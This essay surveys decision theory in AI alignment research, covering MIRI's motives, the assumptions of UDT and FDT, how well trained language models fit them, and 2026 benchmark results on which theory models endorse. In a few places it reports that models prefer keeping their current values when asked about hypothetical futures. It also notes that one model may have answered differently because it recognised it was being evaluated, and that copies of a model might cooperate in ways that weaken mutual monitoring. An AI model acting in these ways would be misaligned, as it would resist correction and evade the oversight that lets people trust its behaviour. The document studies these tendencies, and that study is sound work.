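The texts give the least support to the idea that decision theory was meant as a blueprint for AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein write that their goal "is not to identify practical algorithms, directly". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in 2018 that the institute wasn't trying to make sure that advanced AI systems would use decision theory. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the last part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, rejects the idea that future AIs will be programs in second-order logic, a formal language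 used in the foundations of mathematics.

Yudkowsky did at one time intend to build an AI. In a video that was online by 2011, he described his job as working out how to build a "friendly" AI and then building it, but he didn't say there that UDT or any other particular theory would be its code. His remarks to Cohen come closer to that, because they treat the decision theory as a component that the builders select. He thought that the first advanced AI should have a limited task, and that its builders could plausibly get away with using CDT if the AI considered only a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. He called CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects.

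Even so, Yudkowsky argued for studying the alternatives to understand what one gives up by leaving them out. Mergesort and quicksort are two methods for putting a list in order. He would have more trust in a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug than in one who chose mergesort because quicksort was too hard to understand. In the same way, he wanted people to understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they used.

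In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes a blueprint while questioning whether it would work. Wyeth imagines a clean program with comments that explain its prior and decision rules. Wyeth presents this as a personal ideal, "whether or not anyone else endorses it", so it isn't evidence that MIRI planned to write such a program.

MIRI's researchers most often said that they studied decision theory to clear up confusion. Bensinger compared it to probability theory. Someone who knew no probability theory might, by trial and error, build a machine that reasons about probabilities, but they couldn't predict which designs would work or find the root causes of faults. He also compared decision theory to the law of gravity. Discovering that gravity weakens with the square of the distance is nothing like designing a rocket, but knowing the law makes the design much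 easier.

Soares described the confusion more precisely, using a function *f* that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The AI has to find an input that makes *f* large. It can't calculate *f* exactly, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to specify *f*, because "if the AI takes that action" can be interpreted in several ways.

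Demski and Garrabrant generalize this point. The usual models of rational action place an agent outside its environment and treat the environment as a function that returns a result for each possible action. An agent that is part of the world has no such function to consult. It also has to fit its model of the world inside itself and reason about itself as a physical thing. MIRI concludes that researchers are working with the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that it would be bad if developers were still using them when they built powerful AI. MIRI deliberately doesn't trace particular AI disasters to particular puzzles.

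Researchers still wanted clearing up confusion to influence what people built. Bensinger hoped that developers who understood these matters could aim at narrow design targets and avoid opaque systems whose parts can't be separated. In a 2019 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly said that MIRI thought some kinds of AI look hard to align, and wanted to understand enough to build a kind that is easier to align.

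Accounts of the original motive differ. Bensinger later wrote that the main reason for the work had never been a fear that people would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. Dai remembers a more urgent concern among Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong that an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Soares and Fallenstein's paper fits Dai's account better than Bensinger's. They warn that people could exploit agents that reason as CDT recommends, and that builders of practical systems must make sure those systems have a satisfactory way of making decisions as well as the right preferences. Dai's own reasons included understanding such failures, learning about the nature of rationality and making progress on old puzzles such as free will.

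Yudkowsky makes this forecast when he claims that CDT and EDT agents would often rewrite themselves to imitate TDT. In reply to Bensinger's 2018 explanation, the commenter gsastry guessed at two intuitions behind MIRI's interest. One is that an ideal reasoner may resemble a Carnot engine, the imaginary heat engine that sets an upper limit on the efficiency of real ones. The other is that more advanced agents should behave more like ideal ones, because an irrational agent is vulnerable to "money pumps", sequences of trades that it accepts one by one and that leave it poorer.

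A strong version of the forecast, in which every capable AI arrives at the right decision theory by itself, would weaken the case for doing the research early. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein thought the work was worth doing partly because they expected that self-improving AIs would not reach the right theory.

### Assumptions in the mathematics

The theories rely on five assumptions about agents. For most of these, the mathematics needs only a weak form, but applying the theories to a real machine requires a stronger one.

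1. *The agent has an explicit utility function.* Soares and Fallenstein assume this "for simplicity", and add that the problems of decision theory arise however an agent's preferences are encoded. Their proof-searching version of UDT needs only a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Numerical utilities become necessary when outcomes are uncertain, as in the expected-utility formulas for UDT and FDT. The agent itself needn't store the numbers. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways chooses *as if* maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One sceptic in the 2018 discussion accepted that advanced AIs would probably fit this description, but denied that the function had to be simple or that the AI had to work by calculating it. Builders who want to write an AI's values themselves need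 an explicit function.

2. *The decision procedure is separable from the world-model.* Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm takes two separate inputs, a description of the environment and a description of the agent's algorithm. In versions that use a diagram, the algorithm has to be a single node, and they don't know how to find that node in a model of the world made of molecules. The mathematics therefore needs somebody to identify the decision function, but the machine needn't keep it in a separate part. Later critics attribute a stronger assumption to this research, that one could detach an AI's decision procedure and connect it to a different world-model. Soares and Fallenstein don't say this. A blueprint would need something like it, if people are to write the decision procedure while the AI learns about the world for itself.

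3. *The agent has access to its own source code.* *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among UDT's assumptions. It may sound circular for a program to contain a complete description of itself, but a standard technique called quining makes it possible. An agent needs the description if it is to search for proofs about its own output. FDT's formula needs only the diagram, and someone else could supply that. A designer who has the code can also work out what UDT recommends on the agent's behalf. By contrast, the forecast that agents will improve their own decision theories requires agents that can examine and change the way they decide.

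4. *Inputs arrive as strings of symbols.* Dai's algorithm receives everything it remembers and perceives as one string. Soares and Fallenstein put the assumption more generally, taking the sets of possible observations and actions as given. Without a list of observations there are no policies to compare. In a real machine it may be unclear what belongs on the list. Someone describing Bird and Layzell's circuit beforehand would hardly have included radio signals from nearby computers among its inputs.

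5. *There is enough computation to reason about other programs.* Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm relies on a halting oracle, as one of Slepnev's does. They consider this forgivable because they are defining the best policy, and a definition doesn't have to run. Removing such idealizations was one of the aims of MIRI's programme. Real agents would need only rough predictions, since cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be worthwhile even if the opponent's choice matches the agent's only 90% of the time. The agent must still have some way to learn that the opponent's choice will usually match its own, which might mean analysing a complicated program.

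### Assumptions only the claim of relevance needs

Two more assumptions concern whether the formulas are relevant to the AIs people will actually build, and are not part of the formulas.

6. *Capable agents converge on one reflectively stable theory.* A theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it sees no reason to replace it. Only the forecast needs agents to converge on one such theory, and the argument from money pumps doesn't show that they will. That argument favours consistent preferences, but Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent has the same preferences before and after the copying and still reaches opposite conclusions. Preferences have to be combined with some account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Yudkowsky's own view is that there are several stable end points, and that CDT leads to a different one from FDT. Researchers still disagree about how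 far agents would converge. In a more recent discussion, one suggested that decision theories are more like values than like factual beliefs, so that intelligence alone won't make agents agree on them. Another expected them to fall into a few broad classes, with most or all real minds in the same one.

7. *The theory is short enough for people to understand.* Soares and Fallenstein hope for a formal description that would "fully characterize an ideal decision-making procedure", and hope that people will understand enough of it before they need practical systems. Bensinger's comparison with gravity relies on the same hope, since the law of gravity fits on one line although the design of a rocket does not. There may be no equally compact law of good decisions, and Soares and Fallenstein ask what to do if no satisfactory formalization of logical counterfactuals exists. To clear up confusion,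 it is enough that people can understand the ideal. To check a particular AI against that ideal, they must also understand how the AI itself decides, and a short theory of ideal choice is no guarantee that they will.

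## Which of those assumptions fit a trained language model?

A trained language model fits some of the seven assumptions better than a person does and others hardly at all. Its input is a string of symbols, and exact copies of the model exist. But nobody wrote down its values, it has no separate part for making decisions, and it can't read its own weights. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and the largest share concerns the first assumption, the utility function.

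### Is there a utility function?

Researchers in this area say that a model "prefers" A to B if it tends to choose A, whether or not it feels anything. In one sense, every model then has utilities. When a model must answer with a single symbol, such as "A" or "B", the network gives each symbol a score *s* and chooses it with probability proportional to e^s. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is exactly a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. But the same is true of an untrained network, so the assumption that a model has utilities is informative only if an option keeps roughly the same utility when the wording or the alternatives change.

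Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then fitted a single set of utilities to each model's choices, and the fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models, as the expected-utility formula requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

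Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of choices. They built 100 "ladders" from outcomes in the earlier study. Each ladder has seven statements, and one feature that makes the outcome worth choosing gets stronger with each rung. Models chose between every rung and the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a higher rung over an outside statement at least as often as it chooses a lower one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step series had no reversal. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model with no training beyond predicting text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when two rungs of one ladder were compared directly, the models chose the higher one 97% of the time. So a model could prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but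 also prefer B to the improved A.

This test is strict, since a single different answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail, and 77% of the series did show a reliable trend. But a model that gives the same answer at every rung also passes, and Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat.

The two studies also disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, and that letting the GPT-5.4 models reason first raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, agree with Mazeika and colleagues. They made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some weaker models tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position, which creates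 cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

The remaining inconsistency might be noise around one ranking or come from several rankings. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random each time it answers: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but over many answers the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models and found cycles that no single ranking plus independent noise could produce. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured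 hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. In these dilemmas the effective number of rankings ran from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for a small DeepSeek model.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models have plural values because they learn from millions of authors who disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also took almost five rankings to describe one model's answers about the populations of US cities, which have a correct order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise found that 36 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted a single ranking, and that none of its five models had choices that fitted a single ranking in every set.

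A UDT agent also has to act on its utilities. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of seven models' further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and similar texts for a supposed competition. They promised each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see this promise preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after the model was urged to do its best won 76.8% of comparisons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to models' answers with their actual moves in the last round of economic games. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models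 won for themselves.

So the first assumption holds in part. A utility function summarizes reasonably well how a capable model answers one kind of question, but it is a poor predictor of which outcomes the model will work to bring about.

### Can one separate the deciding from the knowing?

In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant argued that early alignment research had relied on three assumptions about advanced AI, and that language models had refuted all of them:

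- One can detach an AI's decision process and connect it to a different world-model.
- People can understand the decision process, and it has a much shorter description than the world-model.
- As AIs become more powerful, their decision processes approach an ideal theory that people can state.

The participant said that in a language model, one network both stores the knowledge and makes the decisions. It has to learn ideas such as "hypothesis" and "cause" during training, and it stores them in the same tangled way as everything else. Making the network larger makes its decisions harder to follow.

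This is a good objection to a design with separate parts, but Soares and Fallenstein didn't claim that a machine would have them. Researchers can test whether the parts are completely entangled by looking inside a network, or by changing one part of a decision and observing the others.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models choose between tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that predicted them. In Gemma 3 27B, adding the pattern to one task's text and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. So at least one part of the decision, how favourably the model rates an option, has a simple form that people can find and change.

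The pattern isn't a fixed utility function, however. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the pattern rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. The pattern learned from the model's default character also steered the other characters' choices, so the characters share some mechanisms, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying them all. The pattern also doesn't show how the network arrives at a rating, which we would need to know to tell whether a model reasons causally or evidentially.

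*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) changed the ingredients one at a time. Models judged medical cases by diagnosing a disease, ruling it out or deferring. The researchers asked the models separately for the probability of disease, then worked out how bad a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral would have to be, relative to one another, to best explain the decisions. The stated probabilities and these inferred weights together accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions. Part of that fit was easy to achieve, because the models almost always deferred in some tasks.

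If beliefs and preferences were separate, giving a model the correct probability would change only its beliefs. But it also changed the costs implied by the model's decisions, and the models became less willing to defer. Predictions that held the costs fixed correlated negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26), while predictions that let the costs change correlated strongly with it (0.75). When the researchers instead told a model what costs to use, they could predict the effect on its decisions by changing only the costs (0.91), as long as they used the costs it actually adopted. Beliefs and preferences are therefore separable enough to be useful in describing a model's behaviour, but changing one can also change the other.

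The second assumption thus fails in the strong form that a blueprint requires. The weaker form, that somebody can identify the decision function, is easy to satisfy by treating the whole network as the function, but doing so explains very little. The seventh assumption, a theory short enough to understand, has not been met so far either. People fully understand the procedure that trains a network but not how the resulting network works, much as someone could understand natural selection without knowing how a brain works.

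### Is acting on predictions the only missing step?

One commenter on *heresies in the shadow of the sequences* was more optimistic about what training provides. Replying to a prediction that no decision theory would play any important explicit role in the design of general AI, the commenter said that language models are already close to ideal Bayesian predictors, so that "the only missing ingredient is acting to optimize a utility function".

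The answer depends on how training scores a model. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, its penalty is −log *p*. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so a word that follows a phrase 70% of the time should get a probability of 0.7. The commenter compared this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to simpler ones.

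Models fall well short of this ideal when they revise explicit hypotheses. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models hypotheses, starting probabilities and experimental results in a single dialogue. The models' probabilities mostly obeyed the basic axioms, but as experiments accumulated, the probability they gave the true hypothesis fell more than 30 percentage points behind an ideal reasoner's. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, and one model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a related failure. A Bayesian's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, and a 2024 analysis found that language models violate this rule.

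Still, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helped predict what they did when screening for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting social-science experiments. This suggests that training produces something like the probabilities in the decision formulas. But CDT, EDT and FDT can all start from the same probabilities. They disagree about what to suppose when considering an act, which is part of the step the commenter calls missing.

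*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes one way to add it. A model trained on records of actions and rewards predicts the total reward after each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the prediction treats the action as evidence, this is an EDT agent. A commenter replied that this brings back the five-and-ten problem, since the agent never tests its predictions about the actions it doesn't take. Trying actions at random during training would help, but the commenter noted that in Newcomb-like problems this tends to produce behaviour closer to CDT.

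### A model can read its input but not itself

The fourth assumption, that inputs arrive as strings of symbols, fits a language model almost literally. The model takes a sequence of numbered pieces of text, and its only other information is what training left in its weights. Nobody could write down a person's inputs as such a string.

The third assumption, access to one's own source code, fails in ordinary use because a model's input includes its prompt but not its weights. An open-weight model with the right tools could open the file that contains its weights, but nobody knows how to turn those billions of numbers into an account of its decisions.

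Models also report poorly on how they decide. Yamin and colleagues asked the models they tested how much weight they gave each kind of error in the medical cases. The stated weights matched 24% to 58% of a model's decisions, always fewer than the weights inferred from its choices did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' decisions about patients reflected information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. The tickle defence of EDT requires better self-knowledge than this, though people also misjudge their own motives.

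An agent that can call its own model can get around this in a way people can't, by describing a situation to another instance and seeing what it does. This tells the agent something about its own decision function without understanding the weights, but only for the inputs it tries.

The fifth assumption is that an agent has enough computation to reason about other programs. Nobody can prove much about what a large network will do, as proof-based UDT would require, but a model can roughly predict another agent by running or watching it. The model may also get worse at using what it sees. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in strategic games, the beliefs read from a model's internal activity at first followed Bayes' rule much better than its stated beliefs, and that both drifted further from the rule as the interaction went on.

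### Copies share a distribution, not an output

Instances of one model fit the idea of a twin better than any two people could, since they have the same weights and can receive the same prompt. However, identical instances can answer differently because their outputs are sampled randomly. Nottingham argues in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* for describing a model by the probabilities with which it moves from one state to the next. Many of a model's apparent preferences are tendencies that show up over many trials but reverse when the wording changes, and some randomness remains even when the prompt is identical.

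Suppose each of two instances cooperates with probability 0.9 in the twin prisoner's dilemma. They make the same choice with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If an instance already knows that the cooperation rate is 0.9 and that the draws are independent, its own draw gives it no new evidence about its twin's. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so EDT recommends defecting. The earlier result that an EDT agent cooperates if the choices match more than 75% of the time doesn't apply here, because it assumed that an agent's own choice is evidence about its twin's.

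The answer changes if the instance doesn't know its own tendencies. Suppose it thinks that training left it with a cooperation rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. Its own choice is then evidence about which rate it has:

| | Chance the other cooperates | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.82 | 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 |
| Defect | 0.18 | 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 |

Now EDT recommends cooperating. The instances match 82% of the time in both cases, so a measured rate of agreement between copies doesn't by itself show what EDT recommends.

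An FDT or UDT agent could instead treat the shared rate *p* as the thing it is choosing. Each instance's expected payoff is then

p² − p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) = p

which is highest when *p* is 1. On this view, sampling is no excuse for defecting, since a model that followed the theory would put all its probability on cooperating. But an instance that produces one answer doesn't obviously set *p*. The weights and the prompt do that, and the answer is a single draw. One could also count the random numbers as part of the input. Each instance then computes the same deterministic function, but on a different input, as in Dai's case of the numbered copies. This is again the question of what counts as the decision function, and the theories don't answer it.

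The draws can also differ in more than the final choice. Two instances that reason before answering may produce different arguments. If Chawla and colleagues are right that a model mixes several preference rankings, the two may also act on different ones.

### What would it mean for a model to update?

A model's fixed weights define a policy in UDT's sense, because they assign a response, or a probability for each response, to every possible input. When the model answers a prompt, it does what a UDT 1.1 agent does when it looks up its act in its policy.

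Being a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't make a model updateless. Any fixed program has a policy, including one that follows CDT. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a network that pays on reading "tails" and one that refuses are both fixed mappings. A UDT agent is distinguished by how it chooses its policy. A language model's policy comes from training, and which kind of policy training tends to produce is a separate question.

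A language model does update its predictions. After reading that the coin landed tails, it predicts later text consistent with that result. But the update lasts only as long as the words remain in the context. If the line about the coin is deleted, the same weights give the answers they would have given before the toss, whereas a person can't forget the result on request. A harness could use this by having one instance commit to a policy before revealing the result to another.

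The method doesn't change what the model learned in training. The closest thing a model has to a prior comes from training on an enormous amount of text, including many mathematical facts. Being updateless about mathematics might require a model without knowledge of those facts, but editing the prompt can't remove it.

### Do capable models converge?

These experiments give little support to the sixth assumption, that capable agents arrive at one reflectively stable theory. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, but they suspect this comes from overlapping training data, which is different from many agents reasoning their way to the same theory. The finding also covers only the models' preferences, not how they make decisions.

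In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues presented models with futures in which their own preferences between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rate such futures lower the more strongly they held the original preference. Wanting to keep one's values is one form of stability, but the models were answering hypothetical questions, and their answers don't show any attempt to resist change. A model with fixed weights also has little power to change how it decides, since it can edit only its notes and prompts.

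### Do agent loops bring back the explicit maximizer?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that building an agent around a language model supplies much of what the network alone lacks. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident had a written backstory with goals and a growing file of observations. Software selected the relevant memories, and the language model used them to write a plan for the day. One resident decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. The beliefs, desires and plans were all in plain English, so a person could read them and replace the goals without changing the rest.

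This recovers a version of the separate parts, but the network still turns the written goals into actions, and it can do so unfaithfully. When Yamin and colleagues stated the costs a model should use, its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. A stated goal may still be a better guide to an agent's behaviour than utilities fitted to its answers, since Zhou and Ackerman achieved much more with direct instructions than with outcomes the models ranked highly.

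A loop of this kind contains goals and plans but no maximization. Its builders could add it by having the model list the options and estimate the probability of each outcome, then having ordinary code calculate expected utilities and pick the highest option. They would then have to choose a decision theory, because the agent's theory would depend on how they worded the request for probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, asking how likely the million is given the news that the agent took one box makes an EDT agent. A CDT agent results from asking how likely the million would be if someone intervened to make the agent take one box and left everything earlier unchanged. For FDT, the question would be what follows if the agent's decision function returns "one box", and in many cases nobody knows how to check the answer.

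## Which decision theory do current models understand and endorse?

The strongest models of 2026 can work out what CDT and EDT recommend almost without error, and when researchers repeatedly asked two of them which theory is correct, both named FDT every time. The first result concerns capability questions, which have correct answers, such as "What would CDT recommend?" in Newcomb's problem. The second concerns attitude questions, which are about what one should do where the theories disagree, such as "What would you do?" in the same problem. Neither kind shows how a model acts when it plays against a copy of itself, which researchers have tested separately.

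### What DTBench measures

Most of the evidence comes from the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a team at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research created the benchmark, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the great majority of the questions. A second expert checked every answer to the capability questions, so the team believes that a perfect reasoner would score at or close to 100%. Random guessing scores 40%.

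*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, which is about 97% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers then used answers from another Anthropic model, Opus 5, to compute its score on their wider index, which includes DTBench.

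Models have nearly mastered the rules of CDT and EDT, but they are not yet as good at the kind of judgment one would want for choosing between them. The index also tests how well models judge arguments. Models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on decision theory, philosophy, AI risk and other topics, and their score depends on how closely their ratings match those of human experts. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100, because the experts disagree somewhat with one another, and the best models are still well below that.

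### Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5

Anthropic used DTBench in June 2026 to test Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its testing, says that models that lean towards EDT may be better at cooperating with one another without any contact. This could make it riskier to have copies of a model monitor each other, but also easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

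In the evaluation, models with higher capability scores, which measure understanding of decision theory, more often gave the answer EDT favours to the attitude questions. The 2024 DTBench paper had found the same pattern in earlier models. Anthropic also used a setting called "effort" to vary test-time compute, the amount of computation a model uses while answering. Capability and agreement with EDT both rose with effort.

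The effect of effort is informative because the weights stay the same, so differences in training can't explain it, and something about reasoning for longer must be changing the answers. But when the DTBench team later looked for the same effect in the most recent models, the results were too noisy to draw much from, because extra effort barely improved those models' capability scores.

Anthropic then read the transcripts and found that Mythos 5 often considered FDT without any prompting. At the highest effort setting, it mentioned FDT in most transcripts. In 102 transcripts it worked out what FDT or a related theory, such as TDT or UDT, would recommend:

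- In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they favoured over CDT's.
- In 12, it concluded that FDT disagreed with EDT and agreed with CDT. It chose FDT's answer in 10 of them.

FDT therefore matches 100 of the 102 choices, while EDT matches at most 92 and CDT 10. Anthropic suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of these questions.

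The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on Mythos 5's own judgments of what FDT recommends, which Anthropic had no expert labels to check against. If a model first settles on an answer and then finds a way to attribute it to a theory it favors, its answer will nearly always match what it says the theory recommends. This can happen with FDT because the theory has no general account of what depends on the agent's decision function.

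In one of the 12 cases, Mythos 5 considered a version of XOR blackmail with a possible scandal in place of termites. It dismissed EDT's advice to pay as "managing the news", compared the two policies as FDT does, and answered that the agent should refuse.

The reasoning is sound, but Mythos 5 also recognized the problem. The question described it as coming from the literature, and Mythos 5 correctly named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted that "No" was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have refused partly because it was aware of being evaluated. The transcript can't show whether Mythos 5 would have refused without having read the paper.

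Anthropic ran a similar evaluation on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 but hasn't made it a regular part of its testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 (May) lists no section on decision theory, and neither do the 2026 cards for Opus 5 (July) or for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September).

### Do the models favour EDT or FDT?

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 samples when asked directly which decision theory is correct. Fable 5 often added that it favoured the wider family of theories developed on LessWrong. The paper is mainly about how training can change a model's views, and it trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Before that training, Kimi sometimes endorsed CDT, but otherwise it mostly named FDT or UDT and seldom EDT.

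A hundred identical answers show that the models are very consistent on this one question. They don't show that the models would follow FDT where it differs from EDT, and DTBench contains few questions that could. Its attitude questions classify an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither, with no separate score for FDT. On nearly all of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing. The exceptions are mostly problems in which it matters whether the agent updates on what it has seen:

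| | CDT | EDT | Updateless EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |

Updateless EDT chooses a whole policy by the agent's prior and judges each policy as evidence, much as UDT does. Its column is identical to FDT's. One member of the DTBench team said they knew of no case in which the two very clearly recommend different actions. The smoking lesion is the usual candidate, but many defenders of EDT use the tickle defence to argue that EDT also recommends smoking. The benchmark therefore has very few problems of that type and doesn't assume that EDT recommends refraining from smoking.

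The table's bottom two rows also show a gap in Anthropic's evidence. In those rows, FDT disagrees with *both* CDT and EDT, but Mythos 5 did not conclude that this happened in any of the 102 transcripts, which all fall into the two groups Anthropic describes. Whenever Mythos 5 sided with FDT against EDT, CDT gave the same answer as FDT. The evidence that it favours FDT therefore comes from combining these cases with the many others in which it rejected CDT.

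*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's system card, had already disputed Anthropic's April results for Opus 4.7. It argued that Anthropic had mistaken a trend towards FDT for one towards EDT, because the dataset could only distinguish EDT from CDT. The commentary noted that Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Claude Mythos Preview had a nearly perfect capability score but was not close to endorsing all of the EDT answers. The commentary also relayed Yudkowsky's suggestion for detecting FDT with familiar problems, which is to check whether a model agrees with CDT by smoking in the smoking lesion problem and with EDT by taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

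If Opus 4.7 really followed FDT, its disagreements with EDT should mostly occur where the two theories differ. Emery Cooper, who validated the DTBench questions, replied to the commentary with a breakdown of the 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT:

- On 13, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer.
- On 2, EDT differs from both updateless EDT and FDT.
- On 1, the theories differ only because the question mentions EDT by name.
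- 1 is unclear.

So in most of these cases Opus 4.7 was departing from FDT too. For example, in an earlier run it agreed that Newcomb's problem shows that being rational can be bad for you. One of the 13 questions had the structure of a smoking lesion problem in which FDT and EDT (with the tickle defence) both recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of refraining, which would fail Yudkowsky's check for whether an agent follows FDT.

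Opus 4.7 gave at least one non-EDT answer on another 16 questions, which Cooper left out of the count because they also measure something else. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it. Cooper thought Anthropic had probably included such questions in its graph, which would make the model's agreement with EDT look lower than it is.

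The breakdown is good evidence that hidden agreement with FDT doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 didn't always agree with EDT. But it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 prefers EDT, because the many EDT answers it gave were almost always the FDT answers too. Cooper said the team was tentatively planning to measure updatelessness separately, which would mostly require more questions like those in the lower rows of the table.

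### Informal surveys of one-boxing

People were testing models on Newcomb's problem well before Anthropic's evaluation. In June 2025 one blogger found that every model they tried took one box. In early 2026 another tester asked seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, and all seven took one box.

The second tester also asked the models whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, a variant Brian Tomasik had suggested for surveys of people. Someone unsure which theory is correct might take one box in the original problem just because one-boxers stand to gain so much more if they are right. That reason disappears when the box can hold only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident in taking one.

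The tester thought that models that switched were probably not reasoning from principle. That inference is mistaken, because EDT and FDT can also recommend switching. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they calculate:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 ≈ $1,010

In this variant of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek worked this out and took both boxes, which CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend if the predictor is 99% accurate. Grok 4 got almost the same two figures but took one box, which none of the three theories supports. The tester's prompt named Newcomb's problem but didn't give the predictor's accuracy, so a model's answer depended partly on the accuracy it assumed.

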